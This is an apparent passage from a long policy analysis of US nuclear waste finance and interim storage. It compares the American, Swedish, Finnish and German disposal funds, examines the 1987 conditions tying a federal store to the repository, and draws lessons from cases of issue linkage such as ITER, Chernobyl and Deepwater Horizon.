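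The ruling was fair to the companies, but it left the government with a bad incentive. Congress has to vote to spend money on a repository, while compensation for not having one comes from the Judgment Fund without a vote and takes nothing from the department's budget. These payments came to $1.1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to a House committee's briefing in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), about 90 times what Congress appropriated from the Nuclear Waste Fund that year.

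By September 2025 the government had paid $12.2 billion in damages, according to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), which put the remaining liability at $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion. Past and future damages together come to $50.8 billion to $56.5 billion, about as much as the fund holds. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* put the remaining liability a year earlier at $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion.

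Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that Congress will change the law and pay for a surface store. The department's 2024 plan had such a store opening by 2046. Meanwhile the awards continue. *Fed. Circ. Backs Nuke Plants' Win In DOE Breach Case* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld $145 million for the owners of three closed plants in September 2026.

Taxpayers also pay for much of the current storage work. Congress appropriated $55 million for it in fiscal 2025 through the department's ordinary nuclear research budget. The Office of Representative Mike Levin's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (2026) lists $100 million for managing and moving spent fuel in fiscal 2026.

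### A weaker promise for new reactors

For about 17 years, the department has tried to avoid repeating this with new plants by offering their owners a different contract. *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) compares it with the original.

The biggest change is that the department now has until ten years after a reactor's licence and any extension expire to finish removing its fuel. Most American reactors have a 40-year licence and a 20-year extension, so a reactor that opened in 2030 might keep its fuel until 2100.

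The department could also escape liability if it missed even that date, because the new contract excuses delays beyond its control, which now include "acts or inaction of Congress". If Congress never funds a repository, the department could argue that it owes nothing, which is close to the defence that the courts rejected in 1997. If it is liable, its damages for failing to remove all the fuel on time are capped at $5 million a year, in 2008 dollars.

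The risk of delay therefore moves from taxpayers to the reactor's owner, and probably on to its customers. This is defensible as a way to protect the budget, and it fits the polluter-pays principle better than unlimited damages do. But the owner can do little to reduce the risk, because it cannot build a repository or make Congress pay for one. The government could reduce the risk, but it now loses less by doing nothing. Bowen and Ponangi also point out that the public had a chance to comment on the original contract but not on this one. They suggest that Congress hold hearings, or press the department to restore an earlier deadline and remove the exemption for congressional inaction.

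### Sweden: fees that change and guarantees

Swedish reactor owners also pay by the kilowatt-hour, but the government sets a separate fee for each owner, normally for three years at a time. The National Debt Office calculates each fee by subtracting the owner's share of the fund from its expected costs and dividing the rest by the electricity its reactors are still expected to produce. The fee goes up when cost estimates rise or investment returns fall. For 2015, the government almost doubled the average fee, to about four öre (hundredths of a krona) per kilowatt-hour.

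A fee on future electricity is unreliable if a reactor might close early, and Swedish owners closed four reactors between 2015 and 2020. Each owner therefore has to provide a guarantee for the fees it has not yet paid. It must also provide one in case the work costs more than planned. The Debt Office releases money for approved costs without a yearly vote in parliament.

Much of the spending is decades away, so the fee depends on long forecasts, and a small change in the assumed rate of return can alter it a great deal. The system also gives owners a reason to argue for low estimates of the cost, which their own company, SKB, prepares. The Debt Office's review of the figures helps, but SKB knows far more about the project than any reviewer.

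### Finland: a fund that matches the liability

In Finland, the government regularly assesses what it would cost each company to deal with all the waste it has produced so far and to dismantle its plants, at current prices and without assuming any future interest. Each company's share of the fund must match that liability, except for a part that it may cover with securities for a time. If the liability grows, the company pays in more.

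TVO and Fortum pay Posiva's bills themselves, not from the fund. As the work reduces their remaining liability, the fund returns the excess to them. If a company went bankrupt halfway through, the state would have enough money to finish the work. A company that delays gets nothing back, so it has a reason to keep going.

For most of the fund's history, the companies could also borrow back up to 75% of their shares, at interest and against collateral. This made the system cheaper for them, since they could invest the money in their own business. But it also meant that much of the fund consisted of loans to the companies whose failure it was supposed to cover. It is therefore essential to have collateral that keeps its value if the company fails.

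The American fund has also lent its money to the party responsible for disposal, in this case the government. A Finnish company has to repay its loan on a fixed date, whereas the American programme can spend the money it holds in government bonds only when Congress agrees.

### Germany: a single payment

German power companies used to keep the money for waste disposal on their own books and invest it in their businesses. After the government decided in 2011 to close all reactors by 2022, and electricity prices fell, politicians began to worry that the companies might not survive long enough to pay.

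In 2017 the companies paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and the state took over the storage and disposal of their waste. The total included a premium of about 35% of the estimated cost, or roughly €6 billion, to compensate the state for the risk of overruns. The companies still have to dismantle their reactors and package the waste. The fund invests in shares and bonds around the world and reimburses the federal government for storage and disposal costs.

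Germany thus collected the money while the companies could still pay, and the companies gained certainty that they will never owe more, however much disposal costs. Germany still has no disposal site, and its original target of choosing one by 2031 has slipped by at least 15 years. Delay gives the investments longer to grow but adds decades of storage costs, and taxpayers now bear the risk that returns will not cover the costs.

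### The four funds compared

| | Is there enough money? | Who releases it? | Who pays for overruns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unknown, since there is no current plan to price | Congress, year by year | Taxpayers for delay; later fee-payers or taxpayers for higher costs |
| Sweden | Fees change with the estimates, and guarantees cover gaps | National Debt Office | Owners |
| Finland | Fund and securities match the cost of existing waste | Owners pay, then get money back | Owners, until the repository closes |
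| Germany | Depends on costs and investment returns | Federal government, which the fund reimburses | Taxpayers |

The American fund may be less adequate than it looks. In 2008 the department estimated that the Yucca Mountain programme would cost $96 billion in 2007 dollars over its lifetime. Decades of interest would cover much of that, but a new search for a site would add to the cost.

Finland and Sweden do best on all three questions, provided the owners stay solvent. If an owner fails and its securities prove worthless, the state has to pay there too. Germany's arrangement protects the public better against bankruptcy but worse against cost overruns. A country whose reactors are closing has good reason to collect the money early, whereas one whose reactors will run for decades can still raise the fee.

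### Was the site the real problem?

Many people blame Nevada for the failure of the American programme. In their view, the state would have stopped the Yucca Mountain repository however Congress had arranged the money, and money has built up in the fund only because there was nothing to spend it on.

Much of the evidence suggests that the Yucca Mountain repository stalled for political rather than technical reasons. According to the House briefing, the Obama administration dropped the project for "policy not technical reasons". In 2015 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the repository could meet the safety requirements for a million years after closure. Bowen and Ponangi say that state opposition has prevented any appropriation to move the project forward since 2010.

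Experience elsewhere also suggests that the site matters more than the fund. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico depends on yearly appropriations and has no segregated fund, yet it opened in 1999, near a town whose leaders wanted it. Germany has a well-stocked fund and no site. (The New Mexico plant did have an advantage, since it served the weapons programme, which Congress was keen to support.)

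But the American programme was already behind schedule before Nevada won. By 1993, five years before the deadline, Yucca Mountain was at least a decade from completion. Money also influenced the choice of site. The chairman of a U.S. Senate hearing said in 2012 that Congress had "short-circuited the siting process" in 1987 under pressure from public opposition and budget constraints. Investigating three sites would have cost much more than investigating one. Power companies were already paying a fee for this purpose, so access to that money should have eased the budget constraint.

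The need for appropriations also made it easier for opponents to keep the project stopped, because they could do so by keeping new money out of the yearly budget, without repealing the law or proving the site unsafe. Harry Reid, a senator from Nevada, led the Senate majority from 2007 to 2015. In August 2013 a court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review of the licence application. The commission had $13.5 million from the fund at the time. By June 2025 it had $208,718 left, and it spent $376 that month (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025). About 300 legal objections to the licence are still waiting for a decision.

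Even with direct access to the fund, the department could have declined to spend the money. It had applied for the licence, but in 2010 it tried to withdraw the application. The Blue Ribbon Commission therefore combined its changes to the fee with a new organisation independent of the department and a search for a willing host.

The Fox News opinion piece *America can’t duck and cover from Washington’s nuclear waste disposal failure* offers a third explanation, that the companies had no incentive to find a solution because disposal was the government's job and taxpayers covered the cost of delay. Finland, where the owners remained responsible for disposal, partly supports this. But a group of American companies did try. They obtained a licence in 2006 for a surface store in Utah, but state opposition and obstacles from federal agencies kept them from building it.

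American power companies also save for dismantling their reactors, in trusts outside the federal budget. These trusts held $100 billion in 2024, enough for 99.6% of the estimated costs, according to the consultancy Callan (2026). Two years earlier they covered 82.5%. Most of the improvement came from rising share prices, so the figure could fall again. At San Onofre, a closed plant on the Californian coast, crews have demolished 52 of 62 structures, but more than 1,600 tons of spent fuel are still there, about 100 feet from the Pacific.

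The comparison is imperfect because dismantling a plant does not require a new host, but it does show that American companies can build up and spend a large nuclear fund when Congress does not control each withdrawal. Nevada's opposition was probably enough to stop Yucca Mountain in 2010, whatever the state of the fund. The way Congress set up the fund and the damages better explains why Congress has felt so little pressure to find a replacement for Yucca Mountain.

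## Making federal storage wait for a repository

The government could have limited the damages it owes by opening a surface store while it worked on the repository. The 1982 act told the Department of Energy to study monitored retrievable storage (MRS), a federal interim store from which workers can later remove the fuel. In 1987 Congress authorised the department to build one, but only after the repository received its construction licence. The repository has never received that licence, and the department has not built the store.

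### The Tennessee proposal

The 1982 act required work on the repository to go ahead whether or not the store was built. It also required the department to propose a store and at least three possible sites by June 1985. In April 1985 the department named three sites, all in Tennessee. It preferred one beside the Clinch River in Oak Ridge, a city the government had founded for its wartime nuclear weapons programme.

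Reactors east of the Rocky Mountains would send their spent fuel to the federal store. Workers would take the fuel assemblies apart, pack the rods more tightly into canisters and send the canisters to the repository by rail. The Department of Energy's *The Proposal* (1987) estimated that the store would cost $907 million before it opened and about $73 million a year afterwards. It would add $1.5 billion to $1.6 billion to a waste programme of $32 billion to $38 billion, not counting power companies' savings on storage at their reactors. GAO later complained that the department had left out some costs and not fully explored the alternatives.

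Oak Ridge and surrounding Roane County appointed a 31-person task force, which concluded in October 1985 that the storage facility could be safe and could help the local economy. The task force would accept it only if Congress wrote its conditions into law, and both local governments adopted this position.

Tennessee's state government sued the Department of Energy in August 1985, arguing that the department should have consulted it before choosing the sites. In January 1986 the governor promised to veto any storage facility in Tennessee, and the state called the project unnecessary and a waste of money. *MRS Siting*, a briefing paper on the episode, recounts that a federal judge blocked the proposal that February and an appeals court reversed the decision in November. On 31 March 1987 the Supreme Court declined to review the case, and the department sent its proposal to Congress the same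 day. Congress annulled the proposal in December.

### The 1987 conditions

Congress replaced the Tennessee plan with a general permission to build one store somewhere else. Under the U.S. Code's *42 USC 10161* and the sections that follow it, any licence for the store has to include four conditions:

- Construction "may not begin until the Commission has issued a license" to build the repository. (The commission is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)
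- Building the store and accepting waste "shall be prohibited during such time as the repository license is revoked", or if work on the repository stops.
- The fuel on site "may not exceed 10,000 metric tons of heavy metal until a repository" receives its first waste.
- At any one time it "may not exceed 15,000 metric tons of heavy metal".

Heavy metal here means the uranium and similar elements in the fuel, not the fuel's metal casing. The department also could not select a site for the store until it had recommended a repository site to the president, and it could not put the store in Nevada.

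Oak Ridge had first suggested a link, and the department had included a version of it in its own proposal, but Congress chose the strictest of the three versions.

| | Before the repository has a licence | Before the repository takes waste | Overall limit (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force, 1985 | Build the store and accept up to 300 tons | 10,000 tons | 15,000, unless a new review allows more |
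| Department of Energy, 1987 | Build the store but accept nothing | 15,000 tons | 15,000 |
| Congress, 1987 | Build nothing | 10,000 tons | 15,000 |

Under the department's version, the store could have been finished by the time the repository's licence was issued. The department expected the licence in early 1998 and the repository in 2003, so the store would have been useful for about five years before the repository opened. Under the version Congress passed, builders could not start on the store until the repository was licensed. The store could then open at most three years before the repository, according to GAO's *Operation of Monitored Retrievable Storage Facility Is Unlikely by 1998* (1991).

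### Why hosts wanted the link

The people of Oak Ridge had lived beside nuclear facilities for forty years, and the Clinch River MRS Task Force thought engineers could run a store safely. In its *Recommendations on the Proposed Monitored Retrievable Storage Facility*, it worried more that an open store would take pressure off Congress and the department to finish the repository. Tennessee's government had the same fear, and thought the "temporary" store might become permanent because it was so hard to find a repository site.

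A host state has good reason to fear that a temporary store will become permanent. Before the store opens, the state can fight it in court and in Congress. Once the fuel has arrived, the state has much less to bargain with, and the towns that used to hold the fuel no longer have much reason to campaign for a repository. Tying the store to progress on a repository lets the host keep some of its bargaining power, because anyone who wants the store has to help advance the repository first.

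The tonnage caps serve the same purpose. The department pointed out that 15,000 tons was less than a third of the spent fuel it expected the country to have by 2000. Most power companies would therefore still have fuel at their reactors and a reason to keep asking for a repository.

The task force also proposed that the state charge the department a penalty for any fuel that stayed longer than 15 years, but Congress left this out. The penalty would have allowed the store to open early while still making delay expensive. However, it might not have worked unless the department paid it from its own budget, which is not where the damages for late collection come from.

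Some hosts might have refused any storage facility without a link to a repository. In 1991 the Nuclear Waste Negotiator, an official whose job was to find a willing host, told GAO that he did not expect any state or tribe to accept a facility without some assurance that the fuel would leave.

### The store inherits the delay

The objection to the link is that a late repository licence can delay a store that is otherwise ready. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a store could be ready in year 8 and that the repository has a 60% chance of being licensed by year 10. Without a link, the store opens in year 8. If it has to wait for the licence, its chance of opening by year 10 is at most 60%, even if construction finishes on time. If the store also has a 10% chance of missing year 10 for unrelated reasons, its chance of opening by then falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%.

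The 1987 rule is harsher because construction has to wait too. If the store takes three years to build, the licence has to arrive by year 7 for the store to open by year 10. If the licence has a 35% chance of arriving by year 7, the store has at most a 35% chance of opening by year 10.

Supporters of the link can reply that it improves the repository's chances. Suppose the link only delays the store's opening, and an unlinked store would reduce the pressure to license a repository, leaving it a 45% chance of a licence by year 10. The link then raises the repository's chances by 15 percentage points, to 60%, and lowers the store's by 40. That is worthwhile only if a licensed repository is worth more than about 2.7 times as much as an open store (40 ÷ 15). A state afraid of keeping the fuel for ever might well value it that highly, but a power company with a full storage pool probably would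 not.

Delays to the repository also delayed the store. By 1991 the department expected the repository's licence in 2004 instead of 1998. It told GAO that a store linked to the repository could open in about 2007, while an unlinked one might open in 1998.

A late store also loses customers. Power companies have to plan storage years ahead, and a company whose pool will fill in 1999 cannot rely on a store that may open in 2007. It buys dry casks instead. Once it has paid for the casks and the licence to use them, it has less need of the store.

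### What the Review Commission compared

The 1987 amendments also created a three-member commission to study whether the country needed a federal storage facility. The Monitored Retrievable Storage Review Commission (1989) compared building one with leaving spent fuel at the reactors until the repository opened. It judged both options safe and found no single factor that favoured building the facility.

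Senators then asked for more detail on costs. The commission's written answers, now in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, include estimates for a repository opening in 2013. All costs are in billions of 1989 dollars and cover the whole waste system. Present values use a discount rate of 4% a year.

| System | Total cost | Present value | Fuel in store when the repository opens (tons) | Share of dry-storage need |
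|---|---|---|---|---|
| No central store | 26.6 | 9.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Linked federal store, opening 2010 | 27.9 | 9.7 | 4,400 | 24% |
| Unlinked federal store, opening 2000, no cap | 26.7 | 9.7 | 36,100 | 200% |
| User-funded store, opening 2000, capped at 5,000 tons | 27.0 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 28% |
| User-funded store, opening 2000, no cap | 25.9 | 9.2 | 9,750 | 54% |

The last column compares the fuel in the store with the amount that would otherwise have needed dry storage because the pools were full. A linked store would have met 72% of that need if the repository had opened in 2003, but only 24% if the repository had been delayed by ten years, because the store would have been just as late and much more fuel would have built up in the meantime.

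The case against the link is weaker on cost. In present value, the linked and unlinked stores cost the same, because spending on the linked store comes later. The link's main drawback was therefore that it made the store less useful, and a government that cared only about its budget had little reason to remove it.

The federal store not linked to a repository would have held twice the amount of fuel that needed dry storage, because reactor owners could have used it at no extra charge. They would all have paid for it through the Nuclear Waste Fund, so each would have had a reason to send fuel even if its own pool had room.

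The Review Commission concluded that the linked store "cannot be justified", but that the combined advantages of an unlinked store could justify building one if it opened early and the repository was very late. Yet the commission did not recommend that Congress simply remove the link. It told the senators that nobody knew how late the repository would be or how quickly anyone could find a site for the store, and that committing to a large facility would be premature. The commission saw no technical reason for the links, but it partly accepted the hosts' argument and thought that some links were justified, given the fear that the store would become permanent.

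### Storage for those who would pay

The commission proposed two small stores in place of the large one. An emergency store for 2,000 tons would take fuel from a reactor that had to empty its pool after an accident. Every reactor owner would benefit from having this backup, so the Nuclear Waste Fund would pay for it. A second store, for up to 5,000 tons, would serve companies that preferred central storage to buying their own casks, and those companies would pay for it. Congress would reconsider the question by 2000.

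Neither store would have to wait for the repository. Instead, their small size was meant to reassure hosts that the stores could not replace a repository. Together they could hold about three and a half years of the country's spent fuel, at 2,000 tons a year.

The commission described two ways to charge users. With cost-based fees, a company would pay first for its share of licensing and construction, and later for operation. With an auction, space would go to the highest bidders, and nobody would build the store unless the bids covered the cost. Companies could also resell their space if their plans changed.

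The auction avoids some of the trouble with stand-alone costs, because each company estimates what it would spend on its own casks when it decides how much to bid, and an official does not have to. But companies might not bid if they did not know what a licence would cost or when the store would open. The commission therefore wanted the department to estimate the licensing cost beforehand and guarantee to cover any excess from contingency funds.

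By September 1991 Congress had not acted on any of this. GAO saw little urgency, since almost all power companies could store their fuel on site well beyond 2010. In 1997 the House and the Senate each passed a bill to put a temporary storage site in Nevada, near Yucca Mountain, before the repository had a licence. President Clinton threatened a veto, and neither bill became law.

### The Blue Ribbon Commission and the private stores

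In 2012 the Blue Ribbon Commission recommended removing the link between federal storage and the repository. It wanted one or more central stores, on a schedule independent of the repository's, with fuel from closed reactors going first. It acknowledged the fear that storage would become permanent, and argued that a storage programme needed to run alongside a disposal programme that was visibly making progress. Hosts would negotiate their own terms, which could include a link if a state wanted one, and Congress would no longer impose the same link on everyone.

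The department adopted much of this advice. Under its 2013 strategy, a pilot store would open by 2021, a larger one by 2025 and a repository by 2048, according to the Congressional Research Service. But Congress never changed the 1987 conditions, and the department opened neither store.

Two private projects tried to avoid the conditions. In Texas, Waste Control Specialists formed a joint venture with the nuclear company Orano to build a store. In New Mexico, the cask manufacturer Holtec planned a store for up to about 120,000 tons, on land from a group of local governments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the Texas store in 2021 and the New Mexico store in 2023.

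Even if a private store does not have to wait for a repository, it still needs a customer. In Texas, that was to be the Department of Energy. The House passed a bill in 2018 that would have explicitly authorised the department to use private stores, but it did not become law. Power companies could rent the space themselves, but they have little reason to while the government compensates them for storage at their reactors.

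Both states also objected. Texas banned such stores in 2021. In 2023 New Mexico passed a law making them conditional on the state's consent and a working permanent repository, a stricter link to a repository than the one Congress had written.

Texas and a local landowner also challenged the Texas licence in court. A federal appeals court cancelled the licence in 2023, ruling that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no power to license a private store away from a reactor. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three. The majority held that the challengers could not sue because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding, and did not decide whether the commission could license such stores. Holtec abandoned its New Mexico project later that year because of the state's opposition.

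In November 2026, power companies were still storing spent fuel at 80 sites, 26 of which no longer had a working reactor, according to Larson's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (2026). Larson expects the amount stored to roughly double by 2048.

The latest attempt is the department's plan for campuses that combine waste sites with reprocessing. Tennessee was among the five states that signed non-binding agreements in July, in return for federal help with nuclear development. The department hopes the campuses will attract up to $50 billion in private investment, according to AP's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (2026). In Straight Arrow's *The US has a nuclear waste problem*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, called the agreements only a "stamp of approval" that let states raise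 their own money. The department still cannot build a store of its own unless Congress changes the 1987 conditions.

### Was the link to blame?

The link was certainly enough to prevent a federal store, because the law required a repository licence first and none was ever issued. The link is also visible in the department's forecasts, where each delay to the repository pushed back the store's date.

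It is much harder to say whether a store would have opened without the link. Tennessee defeated the first proposal before the link became law. Private companies later tried to build stores in Utah, Texas and New Mexico without having to meet the federal conditions, and each project failed in large part because of state opposition. Local governments in Oak Ridge and New Mexico were willing to host a store, so the state government may have been the real obstacle in both places. But these states objected partly because there was no repository to send the fuel to. A country with a credible repository programme might have found a host with or without a link.

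The link did not save the repository, since it had been in force for more than twenty years when the Obama administration stopped work on Yucca Mountain. Supporters of the link could still argue that the project would have ended sooner if a federal store had been open, and nothing in the American record can disprove this.

Sweden offers some evidence against the concern that a central store for spent fuel would destroy the will to build a repository. It opened such a store in 1985, and its government approved a repository in 2022. But Swedish reactor owners had to pay for both facilities and remained responsible for the fuel. In the United States, a federal store would have let reactor owners hand over their fuel, leaving them with much less interest in what happened to it.

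## Package deals and conditions: when linkage helps and when it fails

The storage conditions Congress wrote in 1987 were an unusually unsuccessful linkage. Governments and companies often link separate projects, and both sides can gain. The outcome depends largely on how much each side wants the other's project and on who must act before the package can go ahead.

### How two issues can make a bargain

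Suppose a national government wants a state to host a waste store, and the state wants a research laboratory. The values below are invented. A negative number means a side would rather not have the project.

| | Value to the government | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Waste store | +10 | −6 |
| Research laboratory | −5 | +8 |
| Both | +5 | +2 |

The state would refuse the store if it were offered alone, and the government would refuse the laboratory on the same terms. Both would accept the package, because each gains more from the project it wants than it loses from the other project. If the laboratory were worth only 5 to the state, the package would leave the state with a net loss of 1, and it would refuse.

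The government could offer money instead, but a payment of 7 would leave the government with 3 and the state with 1, both worse off than with the laboratory. The laboratory is better than cash because it costs the government 5 and is worth 8 to the state. If a project were worth less to the state than it cost the government, cash would be less wasteful.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known proposals for linkage looked like attempts to use power in one area to get concessions in another. Drawing on the economics of trade, they added that countries may also link issues because doing so can let them complete more agreements that benefit both sides.

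Linking issues or adding parties can also destroy an agreement, as Sebenius (1983) pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic*. Suppose a county in the state can veto the package and would lose 3 from it. The state's gain of 2 can't cover that loss, so the government has to contribute. The three together still gain 4, but they now need the county's consent and another payment. If the county lost 8, no payment could leave all three better off.

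Adding parties can help when the obstacle to a deal is risk. Sebenius considers the sale of a business whose future value is uncertain. Say it is worth 100 on average, and the owner would take 90 to be rid of the risk, but a more cautious buyer would pay only 70, so they cannot agree on a price. Four buyers as cautious as the first who split the business evenly would together pay up to 92.5. On Sebenius's assumptions, each wants only a sixteenth of the single buyer's discount of 30, or about 1.9, and the four discounts total 7.5. Companies that share a facility can spread the risk of a cost overrun in the same way.

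The example of the store and the laboratory assumes that both sides keep their promises. If the store opens first, the state loses 6 before it gets a laboratory worth 8, so it should agree only if it thinks the laboratory has at least a 75% chance of arriving (6 ÷ 8). If the laboratory comes first, the government needs only a 50% chance that the state will then accept the waste (5 ÷ 10). The order therefore matters a good deal, and so does anything that makes the later promise harder to break.

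### Permission: reactors and oil wells

Thorbjörn Fälldin, who opposed nuclear power, became Sweden's prime minister in 1976 at the head of a coalition whose other parties supported it. Their compromise, the Stipulation Act of 1977, barred companies from loading fuel into a new reactor until they had shown how and where they could dispose of the waste with complete safety. They could plan to bury the spent fuel directly, or to have it reprocessed and bury the remaining waste.

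The power companies had reactors nearing completion that would earn nothing until the companies met this condition. They set up a joint project called KBS, a Swedish abbreviation for nuclear fuel safety. It published its first disposal design within about a year, and Posiva uses a later version of that design, KBS-3, at Olkiluoto.

The act required only a convincing plan for a repository, and people disagreed about whether the companies had produced one. Most of the geologists the nuclear inspectorate consulted doubted that the companies had shown they had suitable rock. The coalition split over how much more drilling to require, and Fälldin resigned in October 1978. The companies loaded fuel into the first two reactors under the act in 1980, after a referendum on nuclear power. The government did not approve a repository until 2022. The act led to the design, but the owners' continuing responsibility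 for the fuel probably did more to get them from a design to a site.

California passed a similar law in 1976, banning new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, and nobody has started building a new nuclear plant in the state since. While a Swedish power company could hire geologists and write a disposal plan, a Californian one could do almost nothing to meet the condition, because disposal was a federal responsibility.

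The oil industry faced a condition more like the Swedish one after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico leaked for 87 days. No company had equipment ready to cap a blowout at the well's depth. That July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a shared system, which a new body, the Marine Well Containment Company, would run. In November the Interior Department told companies seeking to drill in deep water to show that they had access to such equipment.

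That rule largely solved the free-rider problem, because a company that did not pay for a containment system could not get a permit. It also let companies choose how to comply. Smaller companies formed a rival group that used the contractor Helix's ships and equipment. Noble Energy, which in February 2011 received the first permit for a new deepwater well under the rule, relied on Helix. The Marine Well Containment Company also sells access to non-members, well by well. A newcomer to the Gulf therefore had a choice of suppliers, which Fennovoima never had in Finland.

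The evidence that the equipment works comes mainly from exercises, such as one in 2012 in which crews lowered a cap to a simulated well nearly 7,000 feet down. A company that only wants its permit has little reason to pay for anything the regulator doesn't check. The same problem would arise if AI developers needed a test result before releasing a model.

### Exchange: the site for ITER

By the end of 2003, the governments planning the ITER fusion reactor had narrowed the choice of site to Rokkasho in northern Japan and Cadarache in southern France. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while China and Russia supported Europe. They remained deadlocked for about eighteen months.

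In May 2005 Europe and Japan agreed what the host of the ITER fusion reactor would pay and what the loser would receive, before they had agreed who would host it. Each still hoped to win but had to consider that it might lose, so both had a reason to make the loser's terms good. Japan gave up its bid that June.

In return, Japan could fill about a fifth of ITER's staff posts and nominate the first director-general, although it pays only a small share of the construction cost. Japanese companies could also make some of the equipment that Europe owed the project. Europe agreed to pay half the cost of fusion research projects in Japan, and the two sides valued these projects at about €680 million in total. Rokkasho got a research centre, and the town of Naka got a smaller fusion reactor, JT-60SA.

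This was close to the textbook case because the reactor could stand in only one place, but the partners could divide jobs, contracts and research money however they liked. A research centre that Japan could use for decades was also easier to defend at home than a cash payment for losing the site. The package doesn't seem to have depended on ITER's progress. JT-60SA produced its first plasma in October 2023, while ITER's research is not due to start until 2034.

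The exchange made it harder for ITER's managers to choose the best supplier or candidate, because the partners spread contracts and posts according to a political bargain. Both sides wanted the reactor and neither had to accept something it feared, so the case is less useful for understanding how to persuade a reluctant host.

### Aid for closure: Chernobyl

After the 1986 explosion, the other reactors at Chernobyl kept producing electricity that Ukraine needed, but Western governments wanted them closed. In December 1995, Ukraine agreed in a memorandum with the G7 and the European Commission to close the plant by 2000. In return, the G7 and the Commission would help Ukraine find money for work at the ruined reactor and for replacement power, including the completion of two unfinished reactors at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne.

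The replacement reactors drew new opposition from environmental groups and some European governments, which objected to spending public money on more nuclear power. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) could lend its share of the money only if the reactors were the cheapest way to supply the electricity. An expert panel concluded in 1997 that they were not, though later consultants disagreed.

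Ukraine closed the last Chernobyl reactor on 15 December 2000. Days earlier, the EBRD's board had approved a $215 million loan for two new reactors, subject to conditions. A year later Ukraine rejected the terms, which included higher electricity prices, and the loan fell through. Ukraine finished both reactors in 2004 with its own money and Russian help.

Work on the ruined reactor continued after the loan collapsed because donors had set up a separate fund for it at the EBRD in 1997, with its own contributions, contracts and managers. The project took much longer and cost far more than they had expected, and the steel arch was not finished until 2019. But the donors kept paying, partly because many of them wanted the arch for their own safety.

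Ukraine had given up most of its bargaining power by closing the plant before it had the loan. It could still refuse the lenders' terms, but it had nothing left to offer for better ones. The lenders would answer that Ukraine knew their conditions in advance and chose to walk away. Both accounts are consistent with the 1995 memorandum, which provided for cooperation in finding loans but did not guarantee any.

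### Finance: the laboratory in Kansas

Since the 1950s the US government has studied foot-and-mouth disease and other dangerous animal diseases on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. In 2008 Congress required the government to sell the island if the replacement laboratory was built elsewhere, and allowed it to put the proceeds towards the new building. The Department of Homeland Security then chose Manhattan, Kansas.

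The plan had a timing problem. Scientists needed Plum Island until the Kansas laboratory was ready, so the government could not hand the island to a buyer until after most of the construction bills were due. The island was also worth less than Congress may have hoped. The town of Southold changed its zoning rules in 2013 to prevent large-scale development, and conservation groups sued to stop the sale.

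The estimated cost of the laboratory rose to about $1.25 billion. Congress appropriated most of the money, and Kansas contributed roughly $300 million. In December 2020 Congress repealed the requirement to sell the island, and the new building opened in 2023.

The laboratory went ahead because Congress was willing to fund it without money from the island's sale. If the law had forbidden construction until a buyer paid for the island, a zoning decision in a small New York town could have stopped a national laboratory in Kansas. Linking the two raised no money for the building and left conservationists uncertain about the island for twelve years.

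### What the successes had in common

Sweden and California come close to a natural experiment, because they imposed similar conditions within a year of each other and differed mainly in whether the companies that wanted the reactors could meet the condition themselves. Drillers in the Gulf could meet theirs. The 1987 storage rule made the store depend on a repository licence, which the power companies and towns that wanted the store could not issue and the Department of Energy could only apply for.

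Japan knew its compensation before it withdrew its bid to host ITER, whereas Ukraine closed its Chernobyl reactors while the loan still had conditions attached. A party that has to make its concession first needs either a firm commitment or something else it can withhold later.

The Chernobyl and Kansas cases suggest keeping the money for each project separate, so that one project can fail without stopping the other. But a link puts no pressure on anyone if nothing stops when it fails. The Swedish act worked because the reactors stood idle. A strict condition makes sense when the people it blocks can remove the obstacle; otherwise, it is usually better to let each part go ahead separately.

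These cases are few, and a pattern is easy to find once the results are known. A 1995 agreement in Idaho is a harder test of that pattern. The state agreed to let the Department of Energy and the Navy keep bringing in spent fuel for storage. In return, the department promised to remove the fuel by 2035 and to solidify about 900,000 gallons of liquid radioactive waste by the end of 2012. If it missed a deadline, Idaho could stop the department's own fuel shipments.

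The department began treating the liquid waste only in 2023, more than ten years late, because the treatment plant kept failing its trials. The pattern so far suggests the arrangement should have worked, because the department owned the waste, had the money and wanted to keep using the site. Idaho responded to the delay by refusing small shipments of spent fuel that the department's laboratory wanted for research, while the Navy's shipments continued.

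For a condition to work, the party that has to meet it needs formal control of the task, the task has to be technically possible in the time allowed, and what the other side withholds has to be worth more to that party than the effort of finishing. A Swedish company stood to lose the income from a whole reactor, while the department lost only some research material. Idaho might have got faster results by stopping the Navy's fuel as well, but that would have punished the Navy for a delay it had not caused.

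### Waste sites offered with factories and reactors

Surveys give some support to the idea of making a repository more attractive by adding something else to it. The political scientist Hank Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked Americans, by telephone and internet, about a repository alone and about versions that included a research laboratory or a reprocessing plant. Support rose when the design included a laboratory. People may have liked the jobs or felt safer with scientists nearby to watch the waste. But the respondents were judging a hypothetical facility, and few of them would have had to live near it.

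The US government is trying something similar with the campuses it has invited states to host. In January the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Establishment of Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) listed uranium enrichment and fuel manufacture alongside reprocessing and waste disposal. A campus could also include reactors and data centres. *DOE solicits information from states on nuclear lifecycle hubs* (Rorie, 2026) cites an industry source who said states might find this combination more attractive than a request to take spent fuel alone.

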